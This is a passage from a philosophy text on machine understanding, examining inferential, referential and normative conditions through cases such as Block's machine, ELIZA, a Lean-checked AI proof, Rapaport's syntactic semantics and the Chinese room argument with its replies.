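| Dennett | Yes, because the pattern is still there | Nobody has to, but a visitor could do so successfully |

Chalmers and Piccinini have the better case about computing, since the station's circuits group voltages and respond to them without anyone reading them. That doesn't settle whether a number in its memory is still about air pressure. The sensor still works, so the number rises and falls with the pressure outside. If the station also closed its shutters whenever the number dropped sharply, Dennett would be willing to say it believed a storm was coming, while Searle would say it only behaved as if it did.

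## What understanding adds to an assignment of meanings

Even if everyone agreed that the number in the weather station's memory stands for air pressure, few people would say that the station understands what air pressure is. Nothing in the station connects pressure with altitude or breathing, and if a broken sensor reported zero, the station would store it like any other reading. So understanding a symbol seems to require more than the symbol having a denotation. Philosophers disagree about what else is required, and some actual machines would count as understanding under one proposal but not under another.

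### Five candidate conditions

The ability to draw the right inferences is probably the most popular candidate for what understanding adds. Someone who understands "bachelor" can conclude from "Tom is a bachelor" that Tom is a man and isn't married. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a long tradition in which understanding a concept is mainly a matter of mastering such connections. On this view, a system that never drew any conclusions wouldn't understand "bachelor", even if it stored a list of every living bachelor.

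The philosopher Diego Marconi argued in *Lexical Competence* (1997) that knowing a word takes two abilities. *Inferential competence* is the ability to define a word, paraphrase it or draw conclusions with it. *Referential competence* is the ability to name what one sees, or to pick out the thing that a word applies to. Someone who has read a lot about beeches but can't tell one from an elm has high inferential competence with "beech" but low referential competence. Marconi pointed to patients with brain damage who could explain what a word meant but couldn't name the object in front of them, which suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separate.

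Understanding may also add the ability to explain and correct. An engineer who understands a bridge can say why it stays up, predict what would happen without one of the cables, and find a mistake in the plans. According to the philosopher Alison Hills, a person who understands why something is so can, among other things, explain it in her own words. Haugeland's imagined robot, which defended and revised its opinions, would meet this condition.

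Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that thinking one is following a rule isn't the same as following it. Something besides the speaker's impression must therefore make a use of a word right or wrong, and many readers take him to mean the shared practice of a community. Robert Brandom built a theory of language on this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, a person who asserts something takes on a commitment, which others can ask her to justify and can hold against her later. He contrasts her with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may squawk at exactly the right times, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green" or as implying "That's colored". Brandom therefore agrees that inference is essential, but he means the inferences speakers are committed to, which may differ from the ones they actually draw.

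The last candidate is conscious grasp. Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, imagines a Frenchman and an Englishman who doesn't know French listening to the same news in French. The same sounds reach both men, but their experiences differ, and Strawson thinks part of the difference is an experience of understanding. Wittgenstein doubted that understanding could be any such experience. A pupil may have a flash of insight about a series of numbers and then continue it wrongly, or continue it correctly without feeling anything in particular.

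### A stored table

A program could store an interpretation of some phrases about the two lamps as a table. Under the overlap rule, the table maps both "left lamp" and "red lamp" to L1, and "green lamp" to L1 and L2. Suppose every entry is correct and the program prints a phrase's entry whenever someone types that phrase.

This program doesn't draw any inferences. Both "left lamp" and "red lamp" lead to L1, but no process compares the two entries and concludes that the left lamp is a red lamp. A few added lines of code that test whether one entry contains another would produce "The left lamp is a red lamp" and "Every red lamp is a green lamp", both of which are true under the overlap rule. So the inferential condition is easy to satisfy over a small range, and anyone who relies on it has to say how wide the range must be.

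To apply the words to lamps, the program would also need a camera and some way to work out which lamp in an image is L1, because the entry "L1" is only another string. The table doesn't help the program correct mistakes either. If somebody swapped L1 and L2 throughout, the program would run exactly as before and produce no warning.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block described a much more impressive table in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine. Block imagined a test of limited length for which programmers have written and stored every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints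 the next line from it.

Nobody could build this machine. If the judge made 100 remarks and had only ten sensible ones to choose from each time, there would be 10^100 possible conversations, whereas the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block needed the machine only to be conceivable, because his opponents held that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. He thought the machine had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that its replies displayed the intelligence of its programmers.

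The machine shows that we can't state the conditions purely in terms of output. It prints a stored reason when the judge asks for one, and a stored apology followed by a better answer when the judge points out a mistake.

A small change to the list shows what the machine lacks. Suppose a programmer replaces "Paris" with "Lyon" in one stored answer about the capital of France. The machine will now give the wrong answer at that point in that conversation, but it would still have answered "Paris" if the judge had said hello first. A person who came to believe that Lyon was the capital would also change her answers about where the embassies are and where the president lives. She draws these answers from a common belief, while the machine stores each reply separately and never infers one from another.

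Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, defends Turing by arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. He says a judge sees only the output, just as we judge other people without examining their neurons. This describes well how people decide whom to treat as intelligent, and he is surely right that their decisions have serious consequences. But it doesn't show that Block's machine is intelligent, since he also accepts that readers can see meaning in a text that its producer didn't put there.

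### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the early 1960s, and many people now call it the first chatbot. According to Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum intended it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and on how people interpret and misinterpret what they read, rather than as a chatbot.

In its best-known form, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's message for keywords and rearranged the words around them. A typical rule might turn "I am X" into "How long have you been X?" and change "my" to "your". If a user typed "I am worried about my exam", this rule would produce "How long have you been worried about your exam?", a reasonable question for a therapist. The same rule would turn "I am a teapot" into "How long have you been a teapot?"

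Weizenbaum later explained that he chose a psychiatric interview because he needed a situation in which ignorance wouldn't spoil the illusion of understanding. If a psychiatrist asks a patient to describe the fishing fleet in San Francisco, the patient assumes that the psychiatrist wants to know how he will describe it, not that such an educated man has never heard of it.

ELIZA's users interpreted its replies themselves. In 1988 Rapaport chatted with a version of the program while pretending to be Hamlet. Toward the end, it repeated one of his earlier remarks, which gave him a new idea about the play. He decided that he had learned more about himself than about ELIZA. The intelligence in this conversation came from the person reading the replies, whereas in Block's machine it comes from the programmers who wrote them.

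ELIZA clearly fails the tests of inference, application and explanation. It is more useful for testing the idea that understanding depends on communal norms. Beckmann and Queloz report that some philosophers think a concept can be applied correctly or incorrectly as long as third parties can assess its use. But anyone can see that the teapot question is a mistake, and this doesn't make ELIZA a user of the concept "teapot". Brandom's version is more demanding because it requires speakers to keep track of their commitments and respond to challenges, neither of which ELIZA did.

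### A proof checker and a prover

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs. A small program called a *kernel* checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking a proof in Lean is like checking the three-line derivation in the pq-system, but Lean's rules are rich enough for most of modern mathematics.

In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a Lean proof that settles the invariant subspace problem. An *operator* is a linear rule for moving the points of a space, and a subspace is *invariant* if the operator never moves a point out of it. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space leaves some line invariant, which helps mathematicians break operators into simpler pieces.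 *Hilbert spaces* have lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. The open question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional (separable, complex) Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

The auditing project Go Check Yourself then examined the proof. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three independent kernels accepted the proof, which has no missing steps and uses only Lean's standard axioms. The auditors also expanded all the definitions in the formal statement to make sure that it was about Hilbert spaces and not merely *Banach spaces*, a wider class for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. No kernel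 can do this check, since Lean would have accepted a correct proof just as readily if the statement had been about the wrong spaces.

Lean checks inferences more reliably than any person, but only the auditors could tell whether the theorem was the one mathematicians had been asking about. Lean reports which step fails, but the only errors it catches are departures from its rules.

Claude did more than this. Applying a word to a thing usually means recognizing the thing by sight. That isn't possible with operators, but the closest equivalent in mathematics is to produce an example, and Claude produced one that nobody had found before. It also writes explanations, and Anthropic published Claude's own account of how it arrived at an earlier result about the Riemann zeta function. Such an account may not match what happened inside the model, but people's accounts of their own discoveries aren't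 always accurate either.

Claude has also written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is about 13 million lines long. The proof depends on several deep theorems, which Anthropic reports Claude proved only in the special cases the argument needs. To choose those cases, a prover has to keep track of how the parts of a long argument depend on one another, while Lean's kernel only has to check the parts it receives.

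Claude differs from Block's machine because the machine's programmers could store only answers they already knew, and nobody knew of this operator. A program could in principle find proofs without understanding operators, by generating every possible string and letting Lean test each one. But with 50 characters to choose from, there are about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 characters, so no computer could test them all. Claude must therefore have exploited the structure of the problem in some way. This is good evidence for the inferential kind of understanding, although it doesn't show how similar Claude's process was to a mathematician's.

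| | Draws inferences? | Applies words to things? | Explains and corrects? | Who answers for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | Only with extra code | No | No | Whoever compiled it |
| Block's machine | No, it prints stored conclusions | No | Only by printing stored text | Its programmers |
| ELIZA | No | No | No | Nobody expected it to be right |
| Lean | It checks them | No | It reports steps that fail | Its developers |
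| Claude as a prover | Yes | It constructs mathematical examples | Yes | Anthropic, and perhaps Claude |

I would hesitate most over the final entry.

Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the result before releasing it, so other mathematicians could reasonably hold them responsible for any error. Whether Claude has also taken on a commitment in Brandom's sense depends on whether the mathematical community treats it as a participant.

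The table has no column for conscious grasp because there is no agreed test for it. Most people think Lean and ELIZA aren't conscious, but people disagree about Claude. If understanding requires consciousness, the evidence above isn't enough to show that Claude understands operators.

### Rapaport's syntactic semantics

William Rapaport, an American philosopher and computer scientist, has defended for decades the view that the right kind of symbol manipulation is enough for understanding. He calls his theory *syntactic semantics*, and in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* he sets out its three parts.

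The first is that thinkers have direct access only to their own internal representations. When a person looks at a pink ice cube, light enters her eyes and certain neurons fire. Those neurons represent the ice cube, but they are neither pink nor cubic. Similarly, a robot with a camera builds a representation of the ice cube in its memory and has to work with that. The ice cube causally affects both the person and the robot, but neither can directly compare its representations with the ice cube itself.

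The second part concerns the relation between words and meanings. The robot stores its representations of the phrase "ice cube" and of the ice cube itself in the same memory, whereas people usually think of semantics as relating two separate sets, such as phrases and things. Let W be the robot's set of marks for words and M its set of marks for things. An interpretation that maps W to M is a set of pairs, each with one mark from W and one from M. All of these marks also belong to the combined set W ∪ M, so the interpretation is a relation among the marks of a single system. Syntax, in the broad sense, studies relations of that kind, and a program can follow them using only the shapes of the marks. Rapaport compares this to an English dictionary, which defines English expressions in terms of other English expressions.

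The third part covers what it takes to understand a domain. Usually we understand one domain by mapping it to another we already understand, as when we read the pq-system's hyphens as numbers. But then we must understand the numbers, perhaps by mapping them to collections of objects we can count, and so on. Rapaport avoids an infinite regress by holding that we understand some domain directly, through the relations among its own elements. He describes this as getting used to the domain.

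### Do the marks stand for anything for the machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer objects that a computer's marks affect what the computer does but mean nothing to it. Rapaport agrees that a calculator that finds greatest common divisors doesn't understand them. But he thinks a computer could understand them as well as an algebra student does if it had the relevant definitions and could explain its reasoning. On his view, calculation becomes understanding when it is connected to enough other concepts.

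He also describes an argument by Albert Goldfain about a program that learns to count. As it counts objects, the program generates private marks such as `b4532`, then `b182`, then `b9000`. Outsiders who don't know the order can't tell that these are numbers, but the program can do arithmetic with them and link them to the ordinary numerals 1, 2 and 3 so that people can check its answers. Goldfain concludes that the marks stand for numbers for the program. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only outside readers give a computer's marks their meaning. But the order of the marks doesn't by itself rule out the powers-of-two reading. The fact that the program reaches `b9000` after counting three objects in the world favors the usual reading.

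Rapaport's other main example raises the same issue. Fetzer says that a red light stands for stopping only to someone who knows the rules of the road. Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!*-winning system, could store that rule and reason about it, but Rapaport accepts that this wouldn't be enough. He thinks the light does stand for stopping to a self-driving car, because the car uses the rule to drive. He adds that the car has to store its camera's input and compute its behavior from it, so everything it does with the light is still symbol manipulation. This explains how a computer could do the driving. But the car differs from Watson partly because it is on a road, and being on a road isn't a relation among the car's internal marks.

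### Where the regress ends

The direct understanding at the end of the regress is the weakest point in the theory. If relating marks to one another isn't enough to understand the earlier domains, it is unclear why it should be enough for the last one. Saying that we understand the last domain "in terms of itself" seems to assume what the theory was supposed to explain. And if we don't understand the last domain, mapping other domains to it won't help us understand them.

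In Rapaport's theory, the answer is that direct understanding is different in kind from understanding by interpretation. The marks start out with no meaning and acquire it as the system uses them in more and more ways to give meaning to other marks. So the theory doesn't have to assume that some marks are meaningful from the start. Chess is a good example, although Rapaport doesn't use it here. The pieces don't stand for anything outside the game, but a grandmaster clearly understands chess, and she does so by knowing how the pieces and positions are related.

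I find this answer convincing for chess but not for lamps. As the permutation argument showed, swapping the two lamps' recordings leaves the pattern of internal relations unchanged. A system could therefore be thoroughly used to those relations without anything in them making "left lamp" stand for the left lamp. The causal links that Rapaport mentions could do that, but they aren't part of the syntax. In Marconi's terms, syntactic semantics is a plausible theory of inferential competence that needs outside help with referential competence. (Searle's Chinese room is an attack on the inferential half too.)

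Rapaport doesn't say how much syntax is enough for understanding. Lean's kernel handles the relations among its marks without error, but he would presumably say that, like the calculator, it has too few connections to other concepts. In January 2025 he wrote that it was "not at all clear" that language models understand language, though he thinks a computer could. One of his reasons was that the models seemed to have no mechanism for telling truth from falsehood, or even for recognizing that a sentence and its negation can't both be true. That reason is weaker now, at least in mathematics, where a model can test its conclusions in Lean.

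### Degrees of understanding in language models

If understanding depends on how many connections a system has and of what kind, it probably comes in degrees. Beckmann and Queloz develop this idea for language models. They start from the assumption that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they use research on the internal workings of models to distinguish three tiers:

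- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. One Claude model had an internal pattern that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was a name, a description in another language or a picture.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. It also covers keeping track of a changing situation, as a model trained on the board game Othello seems to do.
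- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

Their main example of the highest tier is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers "modulo 113", which means adding as usual and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. Nanda and colleagues gave the network examples but not the rule. At first it memorized the examples and did badly on sums it hadn't been trained on, much as an incomplete version of Block's list would. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new sums right.

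The researchers found that the network had come to represent each number as a rotation, with 113 steps to a full circle. On the simplest such circle, 55 is a turn of about 175.2 degrees and 71 is about 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full circle plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. Passing the starting point automatically subtracts 113. Neighboring answers such as 12 and 14 are hard to distinguish from 13 on a single circle, so the network combined several circles that turn at different speeds.

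This is a real difference from memorization, of the kind that Block's machine showed we need to look for. Calling it understanding is more debatable. A pocket calculator also uses a general method instead of a list of sums, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its method, whereas engineers built in the calculator's. But a chip with a copy of the finished network's circuit would add in exactly the same way without having discovered anything. Neither the network nor the calculator meets Rapaport's standard, because neither can connect its sums to counting or explain what it is doing.

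Beckmann and Queloz are also cautious about full-sized language models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, one Claude model used a mechanism that estimated the size of the answer alongside others that worked out its last digits. Some mechanisms are general rules, while others are memorized answers or crude shortcuts, and a worse mechanism can override a better one. For example, researchers found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly. The models were still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions, because other mechanisms responded to the content.

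People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are distinctively able to override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They conclude that a model's success, even across a wide range of tasks, doesn't show which kind of mechanism produced it, and so doesn't justify the trust we would place in a person who performed equally well. Lean largely removes this problem for formal proofs, because a proof that passes its check is correct whichever mechanisms produced it, but most of what people ask language models about has no such checker.

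## The Chinese room argument and its replies

Block's machine and ELIZA seem not to understand anything because they produce their replies so crudely, but Searle aimed his Chinese room argument at every possible program, including one that copies how a human brain works. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the classic skeptical argument about whether language models understand what they read and write, a question on which the field remains divided.

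### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program would answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. It relied on a *script*, a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used *strong AI* to mean the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. He did not object to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

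Searle then imagines doing the computer's job himself. He can't read Chinese, which is just squiggles to him, and he is locked in a room with two batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English. When a third batch arrives, he uses the rules to match its symbols with the others by shape and to choose which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions, and the symbols he hands back the answers, but he doesn't know this. With practice and better rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers English questions about English stories. Readers outside the room find both sets of answers equally good, even though he understands only the English stories.

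In the Chinese case, Searle has everything the program could give a computer and understands nothing, so he concludes that the computer understands nothing either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees (his French is better than his German), but he puts his own understanding of Chinese, and the computer's understanding of the stories, at zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several forerunners of the argument. In 1948 Alan Turing wrote about a "paper machine" for chess, a person who followed written instructions and didn't need to know the game. In a 1961 story published under the name A. Dneprov, 1,400 math students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

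The encyclopedia also gives a compact version of Searle's reasoning:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The rulebook has to be more than a huge phrase book like the list in Block's machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that somebody could ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. No finite list covers every such question, so the book has to contain a method for adding. It also needs rules for taking notes, since people refer back to what they said earlier. The man would be carrying out an enormous calculation for each reply, and it isn't obvious whether that calculation would be a form of understanding.

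### The argument from axioms

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated his case as a short derivation:

- **Axiom 1.** Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
- **Axiom 2.** Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
- **Axiom 3.** Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
- **Conclusion.** Programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

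Axiom 1 means that a program's rules identify symbols only by their shapes. (Searle later doubted that physics determines even the syntax.) Axiom 2 means that thoughts are about things. In Axiom 3, "constitutive" means that having the semantics consists in having the syntax, and "sufficient" means that the syntax guarantees the semantics.

The derivation allows for machines that think. Searle says that people are such machines, and he leaves open whether something made of silicon could think too. With a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, he infers that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He denies only that a machine could get those powers just by running a program.

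The story of the room supports Axiom 3 by describing someone who has all the syntax and none of the semantics. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, object that this axiom already carries 90 percent of the weight of the conclusion, so a supporter of strong AI has no reason to grant it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the story, which is a counterexample only if nothing in the room understands Chinese. Searle is most convincing about the *man's* failure to understand it.

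### The systems reply

The system that answers the questions consists of the man, the rulebook, the baskets of symbols and the scratch paper on which he keeps his notes. According to the systems reply, this whole system understands Chinese, and asking whether the man understands it is like asking whether a computer's processor does.

Searle replies that the man could memorize the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, then neither does the system, because the system is just a part of him.

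That last step is invalid, since a man's brain may weigh 1.4 kilograms although the man doesn't. Jack Copeland gives a closer example, in which parts of a person's brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although the person couldn't solve them. Ned Block and David Cole compare the man who has memorized the rulebook to someone with multiple personalities. When he says in English that he doesn't understand Chinese, he is reporting what his English-speaking personality knows.

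Searle expected people to distinguish an English subsystem from a Chinese one. He objected that the two aren't remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But that is what the man knows about the squiggles, and the dispute is about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more.

Searle has a better point about evidence. The only reason to think that the subsystem understands is that it gives the right answers, and his opponents can't assume that right answers are enough. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough, his stomach would understand things too. The stomach is a poor example, since strong AI requires a particular program and a stomach can't hold a conversation in Chinese. Still, showing that the system *might* understand doesn't show that it does. Müller thinks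 the burden of proof now lies with anyone who says that a symbol-manipulating system understands. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* criticizes both sides for arguing about who or what understands without defining understanding.

### The virtual mind reply

Some critics give the virtual mind reply, which holds that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the room. Any understanding would belong to that mind rather than to the man or the whole system. Similarly, a game console can run a character who speaks only Chinese and another who speaks only English, and neither character is the console.

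Cole supports this by pointing out that if somebody asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe the man's height or his breakfast. Cole then supposes that the program also answers questions in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and that in each language it denies knowing the other. Since one mind can't both know Korean and not know it, Cole concludes that if there is understanding here, it belongs to two minds, neither of which is the man's.

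Although this conclusion is conditional, it makes the man's ignorance irrelevant. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that Searle had never adequately answered this point. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's consciousness.

Cole's evidence is weaker than it looks, because answers that differ from the man's show only that the program produces a character. Shakespeare gave Hamlet and Ophelia memories and opinions different from his own without creating two more minds. Block's machine could also produce a character if its programmers wrote the stored conversations consistently.

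### The robot reply

Perhaps the man can't learn what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means because no hamburger ever makes a difference to what happens in the room. Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and mechanical arms, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up.

Searle answers that adding causal relations with the world to the program already gives up strong AI. He also imagines the room inside the robot, with himself still in it. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out move its arms, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes.

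Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, not that every connection is wrong. By 1991 Fodor had gone further, arguing that the man doesn't run the program at all, because in a real computer each symbol has to cause the next step directly, with nobody in between. Searle thought this was perhaps the most desperate criticism of him yet.

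The philosopher Tim Crane suspects that a man who memorized the rulebook and then lived among Chinese people would soon work out what the symbols meant. So Searle's version of the story in which the man leaves the room works only if he never connects the symbols with what he sees around him. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) adds a second room, which the man simulates by following his rules, and concludes that understanding depends on how a symbol user is embedded in the world and not necessarily on how it works inside.

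These critics have a reasonable case about robots, but they have also conceded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A program doesn't include the objects around it, so running it can't provide the embedding in the world that they consider essential. Stevan Harnad, who compares the computer's position to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, reaches roughly this conclusion.

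### The brain simulator reply

Suppose instead that the program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. If she understands the story, it seems arbitrary to deny that the computer does.

Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes, where each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to open, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

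A computer simulation of a pocket calculator really does add numbers. Chalmers suggests that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how its parts are organized. A simulated rainstorm isn't a real one because a rainstorm also depends on water. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding also depends on more than organization, and Searle's example of water pipes that simulate a brain doesn't help to settle this. By this stage, the argument no longer relies on the man's ignorance of Chinese, only on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything.

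The encyclopedia describes a case that counts against Searle's view. A man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron. Searle follows a program in his room to operate the replacements by radio, so that they affect the other neurons just as the old ones did. Otto's behavior never changes. Zenon Pylyshyn, who used computer chips in a similar example, observed that on Searle's view Otto would eventually go on talking as before but stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this, but he would have to believe that Otto had changed enormously without ever being able to mention it.

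Churchland and Churchland think the brain's parallel organization matters. Searle answered such views with a "Chinese gym", in which many English speakers each do the work of one part of a network, and nobody understands Chinese. The Churchlands reply that no neuron understands English either. By their estimate, a brain has about 10^11 neurons with over 10^3 connections each, so a gym with one person per neuron and one per connection would need at least 10^14 people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They see no reason to be sure that such a system couldn't think.

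Searle answers that a single processor can compute anything a parallel network can, only more slowly, so the man in the original room could do all the gym's work. He is right that the man and the gym would produce the same answers. But this settles the matter only if understanding depends solely on the computation, which proponents of strong AI assume but the Churchlands do not.

The *combination reply*, also discussed in Searle's 1980 paper, puts a brain simulator inside a robot and treats the result as a single system. Searle agrees that we would find it irresistible to attribute thoughts to this robot until we learned that a formal program explained its behavior. According to the *many mansions reply*, engineers will eventually build machines with whatever causal powers understanding requires. Searle does not object, because this reply abandons the claim that the program is enough for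 understanding.

### The other minds reply

People judge whether others understand Chinese by their behavior. If a computer behaves just as well, it seems unfair to judge it by a different standard. Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

That distinction is fair, but Searle still has to explain what the extra thing is. His later answer is consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes how he came to identify the mind's intrinsic intentionality with conscious intentionality, and to insist on the first-person point of view. Dennett objects that Searle confuses the claim that semantics can't come from syntax with the claim that *consciousness* of semantics can't. The man in the room can report only what he is aware of, so his report is at best evidence for the claim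 about consciousness.

Evolution raises another difficulty for Searle. Natural selection acts on what animals do, and in his story a system without understanding does everything that a system with it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how real understanding could then have evolved. It doesn't consider one possible answer, that real understanding might be the easiest way for nerve cells to produce intelligent behavior, even if a rulebook and unlimited time could produce the same behavior without it.

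### The luminous room

The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They deny that he has shown *why*, and they make their point with a parallel argument against James Clerk Maxwell's suggestion, in 1864, that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

- Electricity and magnetism are forces.
- The essential property of light is luminance.
- Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of luminance nor sufficient for it.
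- So electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of light nor sufficient for it.

To support the third premise, a man stands in a dark room and pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The conclusion is false all the same. Visible light oscillates roughly 500 trillion times a second, and the man's arm is far too slow to produce waves that an eye can detect. Steven Pinker thinks the Chinese room misleads people in a similar way, by slowing a computation down until nobody would call it understanding. (Dennett thinks that anything so slow really wouldn't be intelligent.)

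Searle rejects the Churchlands' comparison with electromagnetic waves, because the waves have physical effects for scientists to discover and symbols don't. If the Churchlands mean syntax in the abstract, its only causal power is to produce the next step of the program. If they mean the physics of the hardware, a computer might in principle give off consciousness as it gives off heat, but according to strong AI the hardware doesn't matter.

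The dilemma leaves out the causal organization that a program gives the machine running it. The program determines which of the machine's states cause which others, and this organization is neither an abstract string of symbols nor a by-product like heat. Chalmers makes the point with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be sufficient for making a cake.

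Axiom 3 can therefore mean two different things. One is that syntax isn't *by definition* semantics, because a description of shapes and rules doesn't include what the shapes stand for. The pq-system's rules, for example, contain nothing about numbers. Searle treats the axiom as true by definition at one level, and in his presidential address he calls it a "simple logical truth". If he means only this, he is right and doesn't need the Chinese room story to show it.

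The other, much stronger claim is that no machine could come to have semantics by running a program. Definitions can't establish this. "Light" and "electromagnetic wave" also had different meanings in 1864, yet light turned out to be electromagnetic waves. The Chinese room story was supposed to get us from the weaker claim to the stronger one, but it does so only if the man's ignorance implies that nothing else in the room understands, and the systems and virtual mind replies show that it doesn't.

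A program by itself doesn't seem to determine what its symbols denote. This claim falls between the other two, and the backward-wired camera supports it better than the Chinese room does. Two computers can run the same program on identical tables even though "red" comes from red light in one and green light in the other. If those connections help to determine what "red" denotes, the program alone doesn't determine it. That refutes strong AI about reference, as Searle defined it, but doesn't rule out that a running program with the right connections could produce semantics.

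Searle also has an argument that doesn't depend on what the man understands. Suppose the man reads the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while a woman at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Searle asks which semantics the room is giving off. The chess reading would probably need a new ad hoc adjustment for every sentence, much like the rock's mapping to the traffic light, so it isn't a serious rival to the Chinese one. Systematic rivals like the lamp swap are harder to dismiss. But somebody could also read the neural firings in Searle's brain as stock prices, and he wouldn't conclude that his thoughts have no content. The possibility of other readings shows that a reading doesn't create semantics, but not that there is none.

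### A second model in the rulebook

In Xing's terms, the man's cognitive model contains things he has seen, including a class H of hamburgers. It also contains the Chinese marks, which he sorts into classes by shape. His interpretation maps the English word "hamburger" to {H}. The Chinese word 汉堡, which means the same, appears in his model only as a class of shapes.

A comma has an empty meaning for the man because he knows it denotes nothing, whereas his interpretation doesn't cover 汉堡 at all. He lacks surprisingly little, since he knows what hamburgers are and recognizes the characters, and a bilingual friend could connect the two for him in a few seconds. But we can't infer from the missing mapping in *his* model whether the rulebook and the stored records contain a second model with its own mapping.

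Suppose the records include four cards about the two lamps.

| Marks on the card | What a Chinese reader takes them to mean |
|---|---|
| 左 一 红 | Left, moment 1, red |
| 左 二 绿 | Left, moment 2, green |
| 右 一 绿 | Right, moment 1, green |
| 右 二 绿 | Right, moment 2, green |

Whenever a question contains 左灯 ("left lamp"), the man follows a rule to collect the cards marked 左. If the question also contains 一, he keeps only the card with that mark and copies out its last character, 红. For questions about which lamp changed color, he follows another rule and checks whether the last characters in each group of cards differ.

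These cards correspond to the four primitive observations in the two-lamp model, and the groups correspond to the lamps L1 and L2. The rule that leads from 左灯 to two of the cards serves as an interpretation. If somebody changes 红 to 绿 on the first card, the room will output the answers that the left lamp was green at moment 1 and that neither lamp changed color. In Block's machine, a programmer would have to find and change every affected answer separately. So a rulebook of this kind contains something with the structure of a second cognitive model, and the man can follow every rule without noticing it.

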